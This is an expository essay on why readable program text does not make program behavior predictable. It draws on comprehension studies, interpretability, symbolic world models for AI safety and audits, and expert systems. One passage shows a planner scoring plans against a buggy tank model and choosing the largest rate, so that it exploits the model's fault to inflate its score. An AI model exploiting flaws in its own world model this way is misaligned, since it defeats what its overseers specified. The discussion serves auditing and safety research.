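# Readable program text versus predictable program behavior

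## Reading a program and predicting what it does

A person can understand the text of a computer program without being able to predict what the program will do. A reader may correctly explain every line of a short program but get its output wrong, or predict the output correctly for one case and not the next. Programmers encounter this problem whenever they look for a bug in code they wrote themselves. It matters more to an auditor, a person or system that must judge whether a program is fit and safe to use, because an auditor often has the text long before anyone has seen the program run under all the conditions it will be used in.

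### The terms, on a small example

The Python function below models the emptying of a water tank.

```
def drain(volume, rate):
    while volume > 0:
        volume = volume - rate
    return volume
```

These lines are the source text. The first line names the function and its two inputs, the amount of water in the tank and the amount that flows out at each step. In the next three lines, the program repeatedly subtracts the rate from the volume while any water remains, then returns what is left. Execution is a machine's carrying out of the text on particular inputs. During execution the program has a state, here the current values of `volume` and `rate`. With a volume of 10 and a rate of 5, the volume goes from 10 to 5 to 0, the loop stops, and the output is 0.

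A program's behavior is what it outputs or does over all the inputs and conditions it may meet, so that run is one small sample of the behavior of `drain`. A property is a statement about behavior that is either true or false, such as "it never returns a negative volume". A specification is a precise statement of what the program should do. A sensible specification for `drain` would be that it stops and returns 0 for every starting volume of zero or more and every rate above zero. This specification is not in the source text and has to come from someone who knows what the tank model is for.

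`drain` does not meet the specification. With a volume of 10 and a rate of 4, the volume goes 10, 6, 2, −2, because the last step removes four units of water from a tank that holds two. With a rate of 0, which the specification leaves out but the function accepts, the loop never ends.

### Four things people call understanding

People say they "understand" a program when they can follow each line, state the program's purpose, or work out its output for one input, or when they know that some property holds for all inputs. A reader can have any one of these kinds of understanding and lack another.

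Readability is how easily a person can follow each line or rule of a text, and `drain` is about as readable as code gets. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) separates readability from comprehension and notes that readers do not necessarily understand readable code. Its example is a museum visitor who studies a printed program on the wall for half a minute, senses a rhythm in it, concludes "Now I understand!" and walks on. Wyrich would let researchers measure comprehension by a reader's own judgment as well as by tests. But a feeling of clarity is worth little in an audit, where comprehension has to mean knowing what a piece of code does, as shown by correct answers about it.

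To state a program's purpose, a reader has to do more than understand each line. *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Lister, Simon and colleagues, 2006) analyzed an exam question in which half of the beginning students described how a short loop worked, often line by line, without mentioning that it checked whether a list was in order. A reader can tell what `drain` is for from its name. If the function were called `f` and its inputs `x` and `y`, a reader who followed every line might need a while to say what it is for (it closely resembles finding a remainder by repeated subtraction). Ruven Brooks, whose theory from around 1980 Wyrich summarizes, held that programmers generally form a hypothesis about what a program does and use cues such as names to confirm or refine it.

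A reader can correctly guess a program's purpose and still mispredict its output. Someone who concludes that `drain` empties the tank will wrongly predict 0 for a volume of 10 and a rate of 4. Lister and colleagues found the same mistake with a loop that appears to count the numbers two sorted lists have in common. The lists share three numbers, but the loop stops before it reaches the first position, so it counts only two. Of five computer science educators who recognized the loop's purpose, two missed the early stop.

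Simulation, working out a program's output for one given input by hand or in the head, would have caught both errors. But it does not by itself reveal the program's purpose. *Blinded by their Plight* (Teague and Lister, 2014) presents evidence that some novices can trace small pieces of code by hand but cannot explain what the code does, except by guessing from pairs of inputs and outputs. Simulation also depends on facts that are not in the text. If `drain` is given a volume of 1.0 and a rate of 0.1, school arithmetic reaches 0 after ten steps, but Python returns roughly −0.1. The machine's binary format for fractions cannot store 0.1 exactly, so ten subtractions leave about one ten-quadrillionth, which is still above zero, and the loop runs once more.

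Simulating individual runs, however many, cannot establish a property for all inputs when there are infinitely many. A reader who tries 10 and 5, then 12 and 3, then 8 and 2 will get 0 each time and may well believe that the specification holds. Proving such a property takes an argument, and reading is well suited to finding one. Without simulating any runs, a reader can see from the `while` line that the loop continues as long as the volume is above zero, so any number that `drain` returns must be zero or less. If the inputs are whole numbers, the starting volume is zero or more and the rate is positive, the result must also be above −`rate`, because the last subtraction began from a positive volume. However, *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) suggests that tracing with symbolic values, which stand for many inputs at once, probably loads working memory more heavily than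 tracing with concrete numbers.

Teachers of programming make similar distinctions. Schulte's Block Model separates knowledge of a program's text, dynamic behavior and purpose, at scales from single elements to the full program. Scale matters in long programs because a reader can have all this knowledge about each function and lack it for the whole. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) builds on the model to develop a method for quizzing students about their own code.

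### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

The problem also arises in machine learning, whose models are programs with parameters that a training procedure fits to data. Researchers often call some of these models interpretable and others not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that few of those who used the word defined it, and distinguished three ways in which a model can be transparent: decomposability, simulatability and algorithmic transparency.

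A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node in a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions, might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Decomposability corresponds to following each line of a program, but it also requires that the inputs mean something to the reader. Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the model predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so a reader who correctly follows what the weight does can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

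Simulatability, the strictest notion, requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once, and to step through every calculation from an input to the prediction in reasonable time. This is simulation in the sense above, but Lipton notes that it combines two quantities, the size of the model and the length of the computation. A full decision tree twenty questions deep has just over a million endpoints, while any one prediction takes twenty answers. A person could work out the prediction for a given case in a few minutes and still not know what the tree does in general.

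Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but Lipton wrote that they could not prove this for deep neural networks. Such a proof comes closest to establishing a property for all inputs, but the property belongs to the training procedure and the inputs are training sets. It doesn't show whether the trained model ever predicts a negative volume. Lipton's taxonomy therefore has no term for the kind of understanding that an auditor of the finished model most needs. It also has no term for purpose, although Lipton traces the whole demand for interpretability to a doubt about purpose, that the formal training objective may not match the real consequences of using the model.

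Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. On this account, transparency depends less on the notation than on the size of what is written in it.

### Symbolic world models

The models at issue in AI safety are mostly models of an environment. A symbolic world model describes how part of the world works, using rules, program code or a labeled probability network. An agent can use it to predict the results of its actions. The agent's planner searches the model for actions that score well on a goal.

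*Agent2World* (2025) gives a formal definition for models in code. The model has a set of predicates (statements that are true or false of a situation, such as "the valve is open"), a set of actions, and a transition function T: S × A → S, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The line `volume = volume - rate` is a transition rule of this kind, with the rate as the action. In recent systems a language model writes the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of them, WorldCoder, in which the language model produces the transition function as Python code. From then on only the Python interpreter runs, where ordinary deep reinforcement learning would use a neural network to predict the next state. (Some researchers also use "code world model" for a language model that has learned to imitate the execution of programs, as *Code World Model* (2026) notes.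 Such a model is a neural network, and nobody can read its rules.)

Where chance plays a part, the rules can return probabilities. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, built a system that infers the workings of a survival game from a single playthrough and writes them down as separate laws. Each law is a short program with a precondition, which decides whether the law applies to the current state and action, and an effect, which gives a probability distribution over what happens next. One law covers the player's movement, another the movement of a zombie that tends to chase the player. For each observable quantity o, such as the zombie's position, the model combines the laws that apply:

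p(o = v | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(o = v | s, a)^θᵢ

Here φᵢ is the probability that law i assigns to the value v in state s after action a, and θᵢ is a weight the system learns from observation. Training pushes the weights of mistaken laws toward zero. A person can read the zombie law in a minute, but to know the prediction they also need the weights and every other law that applies at that moment.

The other common form is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for causal influences. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses an example with five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on; rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet; wetness influences whether it is slippery. A table of conditional probabilities belongs to each node, and the whole network stands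 for the product

P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

The season takes four values and the other variables take two each, so a single table for all combinations would need 63 independent numbers. The network needs 17, and each has a plain meaning, such as the probability of rain in spring.

Much of what the network implies is visible without calculation. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, so the season affects the footing only through rain, sprinkler and wet pavement. Once the season is known, rain and sprinkler are independent. Deleting the arrows at the sprinkler node models a broken sprinkler. Other consequences are less obvious from the drawing. Learning that the pavement is slippery makes rain and sprinkler dependent even when the season is known, because ruling out rain then makes it more likely that the sprinkler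 was on. Working out how much more likely takes a calculation, which can require a lot of computation in large networks. Pearl also stresses that the network models the environment and not anyone's reasoning, so a separate program answers questions from it.

### What safety researchers hoped for, and what an auditor needs

A neural network stores what it has learned in many unlabeled numerical weights. By comparison, code and labeled diagrams look like something a person could check. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the general reason for moving a world model out of a language model and into code is that people can then inspect, replay and independently verify it. Safety researchers have built larger plans on the same idea. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that being able to read and edit only the world model of a highly capable AI would be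 enough to align it, even if its plans stayed opaque, because designers could then define its goals in terms of the model's own abstract concepts instead of easily measured signals. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for synthesizing standalone world models, asks for one in a symbolic language. It compares interpreting such a model to learning new physics from a textbook while also trying to "understand a vast complex codebase". Understanding a codebase that large is hard, and nobody does it completely.

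It is uncertain how much knowledge can take this form. The speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* conjectures that the more intelligent a neural network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example that points to a limit: a physicist can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm, but not the image processing they use to recognize their mother. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* takes up a further dispute, over whether the names in such a model mean what they appear to mean.

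If the readable model exists, an auditor would also want two things described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024): a safety specification, which is a property the system ought to have, and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, but it need not describe the whole world. For the tank, the auditor therefore has to ask whether the rules match the real tank and which inputs, if any, yield a negative volume.

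The last of these questions becomes pressing once a planner uses the model. Suppose the planner chooses the rate and scores each plan by how much water leaves a tank that holds 10 units. At a rate of 5, `drain` ends with the volume at 0, and 10 units have left. At a rate of 9, the volume goes from 10 to 1 to −8, so the planner counts 18 units. At a rate of 1,000, it counts 1,000. A planner that searches for the highest score will therefore pick the largest rate available, and an auditor who had followed every line and checked the run at a rate of 5 would not have predicted this.

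## How often people predict short programs correctly

Even a careful reader can expect the four-line function `drain` to return 0 when it returns −2. Researchers measure how common such errors are by showing people a short program and asking for its exact output. The answers are easy to grade because only one is right. The task directly tests how well people simulate a program, but it tests other kinds of understanding only to the extent that people use them to work out the output.

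### Ten small Python programs

In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people to predict what ten Python programs would print. The programs had 3 to 24 lines and used nothing beyond an introductory course. All participants had some Python experience, though 94 had a year or less. Of 1,602 answers, 1,007 (63%) matched the output exactly. This measure is a little harsh, since it excludes answers with the right numbers but a misplaced comma. Results also varied widely by program. Almost everyone correctly worked out the areas of two rectangles, while answers for the longest program received an average grade of about 5 out of 10.

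Each program came in two or three versions with small differences. One version of the simplest program looked like this (in current Python syntax):

```
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

The indentation puts the last line inside the loop, so the program prints "Done counting" four times, once after each number. Participants took the last line to be outside the loop in 59% of answers to this version, compared with 15% of answers to the version without the two blank lines. Python ignores blank lines, so both versions behave identically. Hansen and colleagues note that blank lines usually go with higher readability ratings, but here they roughly quadrupled the rate of a basic error. More experienced programmers were not significantly less likely to make it.

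Another program defined functions called `add_1` and `twice`. A shortened version with only one of them shows the problem:

```
def twice(num):
    num = num * 2

added = 4
twice(added)
print(added)
```

This prints 4. `num` is local to the function, so giving it a new value doesn't change `added`. The function also returns nothing, so Python discards the doubled number. The full program also prints 4, although it calls the two functions alternately, twice each, and a reader who trusts their names will count 5, 10, 11, 22. Participants with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22, but around half of all participants got the program wrong. The same mistake in a symbolic world model could produce a rule named `open_valve` that leaves the valve shut.

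Years of Python experience raised scores slightly overall, but made a particular mistake more likely in one program. The program prints the numbers in each of two lists that fall within a certain range, then prints the numbers that the original, unfiltered lists have in common. The correct final line is [8, 9, 0], but in 22% of cases participants wrote [8], the only number the filtered lists share. One of them later explained that comparing the filtered lists had seemed the logical next step. In most real programs it would have been, because programmers seldom compute something and then ignore it. People who have read a lot of code learn to expect computed results to be used later, which saves them time but can mislead them when a program doesn't use those results.

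Experience did help with difficulties that people had already met in ordinary code. When one program defined its functions in a different order from their use, readers slowed down, but experienced ones slowed down less. An auditor can reasonably prefer an experienced reader for conventional code, but that reader may be more likely to stop tracing too early when code breaks conventions.

### Small patterns that mislead

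In the counting program, the misleading feature was two blank lines. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest pieces of code that mislead readers. They took candidates from a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs and tested them on 73 participants. Gopstein (2017), in *Atoms of Confusion*, defines confusion as a programmer believing that code will behave differently than it does, so a confused programmer may not feel confused.

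The experiment used 126 snippets averaging four lines, arranged in pairs that did the same thing with and without a pattern suspected of confusing readers. Of the 19 suspected patterns, 15 caused significantly more wrong answers than their plain equivalents. One known pattern is implicit type conversion, as when C stores 2.9 in a whole-number variable and silently keeps only 2. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the experiment in Java with 132 students. For 7 of the 14 patterns tested, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make mistakes than with the plain equivalents. Such patterns appear on average once every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, according to *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018).

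All these percentages are imperfect measures of comprehension. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) had five students and nine professionals reason aloud about some of the same C snippets. Some gave the right output while misunderstanding the code, and others understood the suspect pattern but made a mistake on an unrelated part of the snippet. Correctly predicting one output is therefore only weak evidence that an auditor has understood the program.

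### Disguised code and misleading names

A more recent experiment found much lower accuracy. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 questions each. Every question showed a Python or JavaScript function and asked for the result of one call to it. The original functions had fewer than 15 lines, but most participants saw versions that had been obfuscated in various ways, meaning rewritten to be harder to follow without changing their behavior. Of the 600 answers, 36.5% were correct. The table gives the percentage for each version of the code.

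| Version of the code | JavaScript | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| Uninformative names | 21.3 | 52.5 | 38.7 |
| Misleading names | 26.2 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Rearranged control flow | 25.8 | 42.6 | 34.1 |
| Uninformative names and rearranged control flow | 15.9 | 48.2 | 31.1 |

Across both languages, the strongest obfuscation lowered accuracy from 40.46% to 31.09%, while misleading names lowered it by only 2.44 points. With misleading names, accuracy was 17 points lower in JavaScript but 12.5 points higher in Python, and these differences largely cancel out in the average. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that readers were tempted to guess from the original Python names but traced the code when the names were strange. This is plausible, but each language-and-version group has only about 60 answers, and a 12.5-point gap between groups of that size can easily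 arise by chance, as can the overall nine-point drop. The JavaScript decline from 43.3% to 15.9% is too large to dismiss as chance.

The comparison also provides little evidence about how much a good function name helps. Even in the original versions, the experimenters replaced the function's name with a neutral placeholder, `myFunct`, so they were comparing a misleading name with an uninformative one rather than an accurate one.

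Response times fit the idea that misleading names cause more errors when people read hastily. In the original code and in the versions with uninformative names, correct answers tended to come faster than wrong ones, as would be expected if fluent readers are both quicker and more accurate. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones. The very longest attempts, however, were mostly wrong.

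Some questions tested stamina more than reading. One function computes a sequence in which each number is the sum of the three before it, and participants had to give the value for an input of 14, which is 927. Tracing the function's calls to itself literally means following more than 3,000 of them, while working upward from the smallest values takes twelve additions. One of the twelve participants who saw this function with its original or misleading names got it right. Most of the wrong answers were small numbers such as 3 or 5, or numbers close to the input.

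Half of the participants behind the 40% figure had no experience in at least one of the two languages, and five had none in either. They worked with pencil and paper for 75 minutes and could not run any code. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of a professional auditor's success rate. On the Python questions, participants with up to a year of Python answered 51% correctly, compared with 32% for those with none. Most of Hansen's participants, by contrast, had to pass a Python test before they could take part, which may account for some of the difference between the two experiments. Both experiments make it hard to believe that a program is easy to predict just because it fits on half a page.

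### Whether a score can tell which code people will misread

If length is a poor guide to where readers are likely to go wrong, an auditor could look for another measurable feature of the text. Software engineers have proposed many. Cyclomatic complexity, a well-known one, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Others measure line length, the number of parameters, how clear the names are or how well the comments match the code.

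In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 such metrics, including a few that describe the reader's experience. They took 50 methods (functions that belong to a larger structure) from ten widely used Java systems. Most of the methods were 30 to 70 lines long, much longer than the programs above. The 63 participants were mostly students but included 13 professional developers. They could look up other parts of the system and search the web. Participants who said they understood a method then had to answer three questions without seeing it, about the meaning of a name and the purpose of two calls to other code.

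Across 444 evaluations, none of the 121 metrics captured how well people understood the code. The strongest correlations were around 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cyclomatic complexity did no better than the rest. In one of the strongest correlations, people gave slightly worse answers about methods whose parts shared more vocabulary, although shared vocabulary should make code easier to follow.

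Participants' judgments of their own understanding were also unreliable. They said they understood the method in about 69% of evaluations, but in roughly three in ten of those cases (about 20% of all evaluations) they then got at least two of the three questions wrong. They could no longer see the method when they answered, so some of these errors may be due to forgetting.

Scalabrino and colleagues illustrate the gap between readability and comprehension with four lines of Java that attach a website's cookies to a request. One of them is:

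```
String cookies = CookieManager.getInstance().getCookie(url);
```

A developer who does not know `getCookie` cannot tell from this line whether it might return nothing, stop the program with an error or change something elsewhere. They would have to read a library's code or documentation to find out, even though the names are clear and all the readability metrics in the literature would rate the snippet as readable. The same problem arises whenever a rule in a world model calls a function that the reader has not looked up.

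Metrics might work better together than alone. According to Scalabrino and colleagues, Trockman and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier, smaller version of the data and could separate understandable from less understandable code to some extent by combining metrics. The effects were small. When Scalabrino's team built its own combined models, the best one still misclassified a third of cases.

De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, confirmed that models that predict how easy a single snippet is to understand barely improve on naive guessing, and often do worse. Models that predict which of two snippets people will find easier did considerably better. Such a model could help a team choose between two ways of writing the same rule, but it doesn't establish that readers will understand the chosen version. Most of the data were students' ratings of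 how readable code looked, and only a small part came from tests of what people had understood.

The metrics may do badly because readers differ more than program texts do. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, had students repair faulty Java methods and found no correlation between code metrics and repair time. The slowest successful student often took nearly twice as long as the fastest on the same method. This is weak evidence, because the study had only seven participants. In Scalabrino's larger experiment, scores varied only slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person.

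### AI models as readers

An auditor can also ask an AI model to read the code. The best models surpassed these human results on short functions some time ago, although the people and the models were tested on different programs. In *TREAT* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted every output correctly in the Java part of the test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87.8% on a mixture of Java and Python tasks, and small models often scored below 50%. The mixture included the reverse task of finding an input that leads to a given output, which is close to what an auditor does when looking for a volume and rate that make `drain` return a negative number. Many mid-range and weaker models scored below 60% on the Python version of this reverse task.

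Longer computations remain difficult for models. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, one for an input that produces a short run and one for an input that produces a longer run. The other two ask for the values of certain variables during the longer run, one at a point inside a loop and one immediately after the loop. The models could not execute code. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right. "Reasoning" means the model works through intermediate steps before answering.

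| Model | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

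One case is a short loop that reads a string of zeros and ones and adds to a running total. The short input, 00110, takes five passes and gives 9. The long input repeats 01 until it has 1,002 characters, and gives 251,502. A person could trace all 1,002 passes, but it is easier to notice that the first 01 adds 2 to the total and each later one adds 2 more than the one before, so the total is 2 + 4 + … + 1,002, or 501 × 502. A correct answer on a long run may therefore come from reasoning about the program rather than tracing it. The benchmark records only answers, so it doesn't show which method a model used.

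Among the Python programs, switching from the short input to the long one turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. A longer input also changes the numbers involved and which branches run, so Chen and colleagues do not conclude that models lose track as runs get longer. They also found that cyclomatic complexity did not consistently predict the models' errors, much as it failed to predict people's. The hardest material was a single network optimization routine from a widely used Python library. The best model setting answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly. One routine can't represent all library code, but the result suggests that a score on contest programs may not carry over to the code an auditor is reviewing.

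*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found this weakness on intermediate values. It uses 60 problems, each with several programs that give the same outputs but are written differently. When GPT-5 answered directly, it scored 84.62 out of 100 on a measure that requires every output to be right for every version of a program. On questions about values during the run, it scored 18.96, which rose to 64.93 when it was asked to reason step by step. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between outputs and intermediate values as a sign that models reach correct outputs by shallow shortcuts. Some shortcuts are sound, as 501 × 502 is, but an auditor who wants to know why a program gives a surprising result needs the intermediate values, and GPT-5 got most of them wrong when it answered directly.

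Models also tended to do best on code written by models of their own family. If one language model writes a world model and a related one reads it, the text may seem more predictable than it would to an outside reader. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about long stretches of Python, and their accuracy fell by 15 to 35 points when they had to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 80.5% to 42.5%. "Does this rule open the valve or close it?" is therefore probably an easier question for a model than "What does this rule do?"

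An auditor who can run a program on a given input doesn't need a person or an AI to predict the result, because running it gives the exact output, including for the 7% of short runs that the strongest model in Chen's benchmark got wrong. An AI reader is more useful for suggesting which inputs to run and for reading far more text than a person has time for. When a capable reader predicts the wrong output, that part of the program also deserves a closer look. Chen and colleagues don't claim more than this for an AI reader, and write that establishing correctness still requires a specification and independent verification. Their questions, like those in the human experiments, are each about a single run, not a property of all runs.

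## What reviewers find and miss in large systems

Reviewers usually look for faults, the places where a program departs from what it should do. This is easier than predicting every output, because the reviewer only has to notice the wrong ones. On small programs, careful reading finds faults at least as well as testing.

### Reading compared with testing

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in four programs: a text formatter, a plotting program, a set of list routines and a small database of references. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 known faults, most of them made by the original programmers. Each participant examined three of the programs, using a different method for each.

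Code readers had the specification and the source text but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program, but never saw its text. Structural testers used the text to choose inputs that would execute every statement, and only afterwards compared the outputs with the specification. The table shows the average number of faults each person found per program.

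| Method | Professionals | First student group | Second student group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 4.10 | 3.00 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 4.45 | 3.77 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 3.28 | 3.08 |

The professionals did best by reading, although they had mostly used functional testing in their work and believed it was the most effective method. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. In the first student group, reading and functional testing did equally well, and both did better than structural testing. The differences in the second student group were small enough to be due to chance.

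The testers' inputs made only about two-thirds of the faults visible in the output, and the testers noticed about 70% of the visible ones. The professionals' tests executed 97% of the program's statements on average, but the percentage executed did not correlate with the number of faults found.

The methods also differed in the kinds of faults they caught. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers found about three in ten, and structural testers found a quarter. Functional testing was best at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch, so an auditor who can both read the code and test it has good reason to do both.

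Even so, the professionals found only about half of the faults, averaged over the three methods, but thought they had found 75%. Readers judged their own success most accurately. Their estimates correlated strongly with what they had found (0.79, where 1 is perfect), while functional testers' estimates did not correlate at all. Basili and Selby note that two experiments from the 1970s were less favorable to reading. In one, reading did worse than functional testing, and in the other, the two were equally effective but reviews cost more. Both experiments used other ways of reading, so the advantage may come from the disciplined method of working upward from small pieces rather than from reading in general.

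Security flaws are harder for reviewers to find. Researchers later hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These were of three common kinds, including SQL injection, in which the database runs text typed by a visitor as a command. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their apparent skill may partly have been a greater willingness to report things.

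Security flaws are hard to find partly because a specification normally describes what a program should do with sensible inputs, while a reviewer has to imagine hostile ones and may not be trying to. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers which issues they focus on when they review code, only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. In a related experiment, many developers who had missed a fault in how a program checked its input found it after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability, though 60 participants still could not. An auditor can apply this with little effort by asking reviewers to check a particular property instead of asking whether the code looks right.

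### How readable rules combine into unforeseen behavior

The programs in these experiments were small. In a large system, a reader also has to work out how parts that make sense separately affect one another, and this can be hard with very little text. Suppose the model of an automatic water tank contains three rules:

```
if level > 8: drain = "open"
if drain == "open": pump = "on"
if pump == "on": drain = "closed"
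```

Each rule has a sensible purpose. The first prevents an overflow. The second runs the inlet pump, which brings fresh water into the tank, to flush the drain pipe whenever the drain is open. The third saves water by closing the drain while the pump fills the tank.

Suppose the program applies the rules from top to bottom once a minute, and the level reaches 9 with the drain closed and the pump off. The first rule opens the drain. Because the drain is open, the second rule starts the pump, and because the pump is on, the third rule closes the drain again. The pass ends with a nearly full tank, a closed drain and a running pump. Every later pass ends the same way because nothing turns the pump off, so the tank overflows. The program responds to a high water level by adding water, although no single rule contains that instruction.

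The rules affect one another because they share state. The second rule doesn't refer to the level, but it depends on `drain`, which the first rule sets according to the level. A reader who reads the rules one at a time will see three correct statements about `drain` and `pump` without noticing that the third cancels the first.

The order of execution matters as well. If the program applies the same rules from bottom to top, the first rule runs last, so any pass that starts with the level above 8 ends with the drain open. As long as the drain carries more water than the pump supplies, the level then hovers around 8 and the tank never overflows. The text of each rule is identical in the two cases. In many rule-based systems, a separate program chooses which rule to apply next, so the order may not be visible in the rules at all. (Some designs avoid this problem. The survival-game model by Khan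 and colleagues multiplies the probabilities from its laws together, and multiplication gives the same result in any order.)

Parts of a program can also rest on conflicting assumptions. The list routines in Basili and Selby's experiment contain an example. One function creates an empty list by setting a counter to 0, another adds 1 to the counter for each new element, and a third computes the list's length as the counter minus 1. After the first element is added, the counter is 1 and the program reports a length of 0. A reviewer who reads only the third function can't tell that it is wrong, because it would be correct if the other two kept the counter one higher than the number of elements.

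In a system with three rules, a reviewer can try every combination. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three, and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more in all.

| Rules | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of any size from two up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The overflow happens only when all three tank rules apply. With only the first two, the drain stays open, and with either other pair, the pump never starts in this situation. A reviewer who checked every pair of rules would therefore have missed the overflow.

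These figures are upper limits, and most programs fall far below them. Two rules can affect each other directly only if one changes a value that the other uses or changes. A reviewer who searches the text for `drain` finds all three rules at once. Named variables make this possible, and a neural network's weights offer nothing like it. Programmers also divide systems into modules that share as little state as possible, so that a reviewer can ignore most combinations. But some rules are connected through the modeled world rather than through a shared name. The example would be harmless without a rule elsewhere in the model that makes the level rise when the pump is on, and a search for `drain` wouldn't find that rule.

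### Expert systems as a test

Symbolic world models large enough to test these concerns are still rare, but companies and hospitals had similar systems decades ago. These expert systems, which researchers began developing in the 1960s, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules that people could read and edit.

One of the best known was XCON, originally called R1, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its machines. Customers could choose from many options, so most of the systems Digital sold were one of a kind. XCON worked out which components each order needed and how they fit together. In seven years it grew to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it. *Assessing the Maintainability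 of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) examined whether the new version would be easier to maintain.

A set of 6,200 rules has about 19.2 million pairs. At a minute per pair, one person would need 160 working years to check them all, and some 3,100 rules would change in the first year. Still, XCON is only partial evidence that readers can't keep track of how rules interact, because sixty rule changes a week would strain any team even if no two rules affected each other. The case does show that people can build a readable rule base that works well and still struggle to change it safely. An auditor of a symbolic world model faces the same problem each time someone updates the model, because an earlier review no longer covers the rules that the update affects.

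MYCIN, a Stanford expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, had a different weakness. Its rules were legible enough that William Clancey set out to turn them into a course for medical students. The attempt led him to study the rules closely, and *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) reports that much of the knowledge behind MYCIN's design was missing from them. The rules linked findings to diagnoses but left out the disease processes that justified the links. They also played different roles and had different kinds of justification, and the people who wrote them did not record why they chose and ordered the conditions as they did.

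For example, one MYCIN rule checks that the patient is an adult before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN asked the doctor about each one in turn, and checking age first kept it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Someone who tidied up the rule by reordering these conditions would change how the program behaved without changing the rule's logical meaning.

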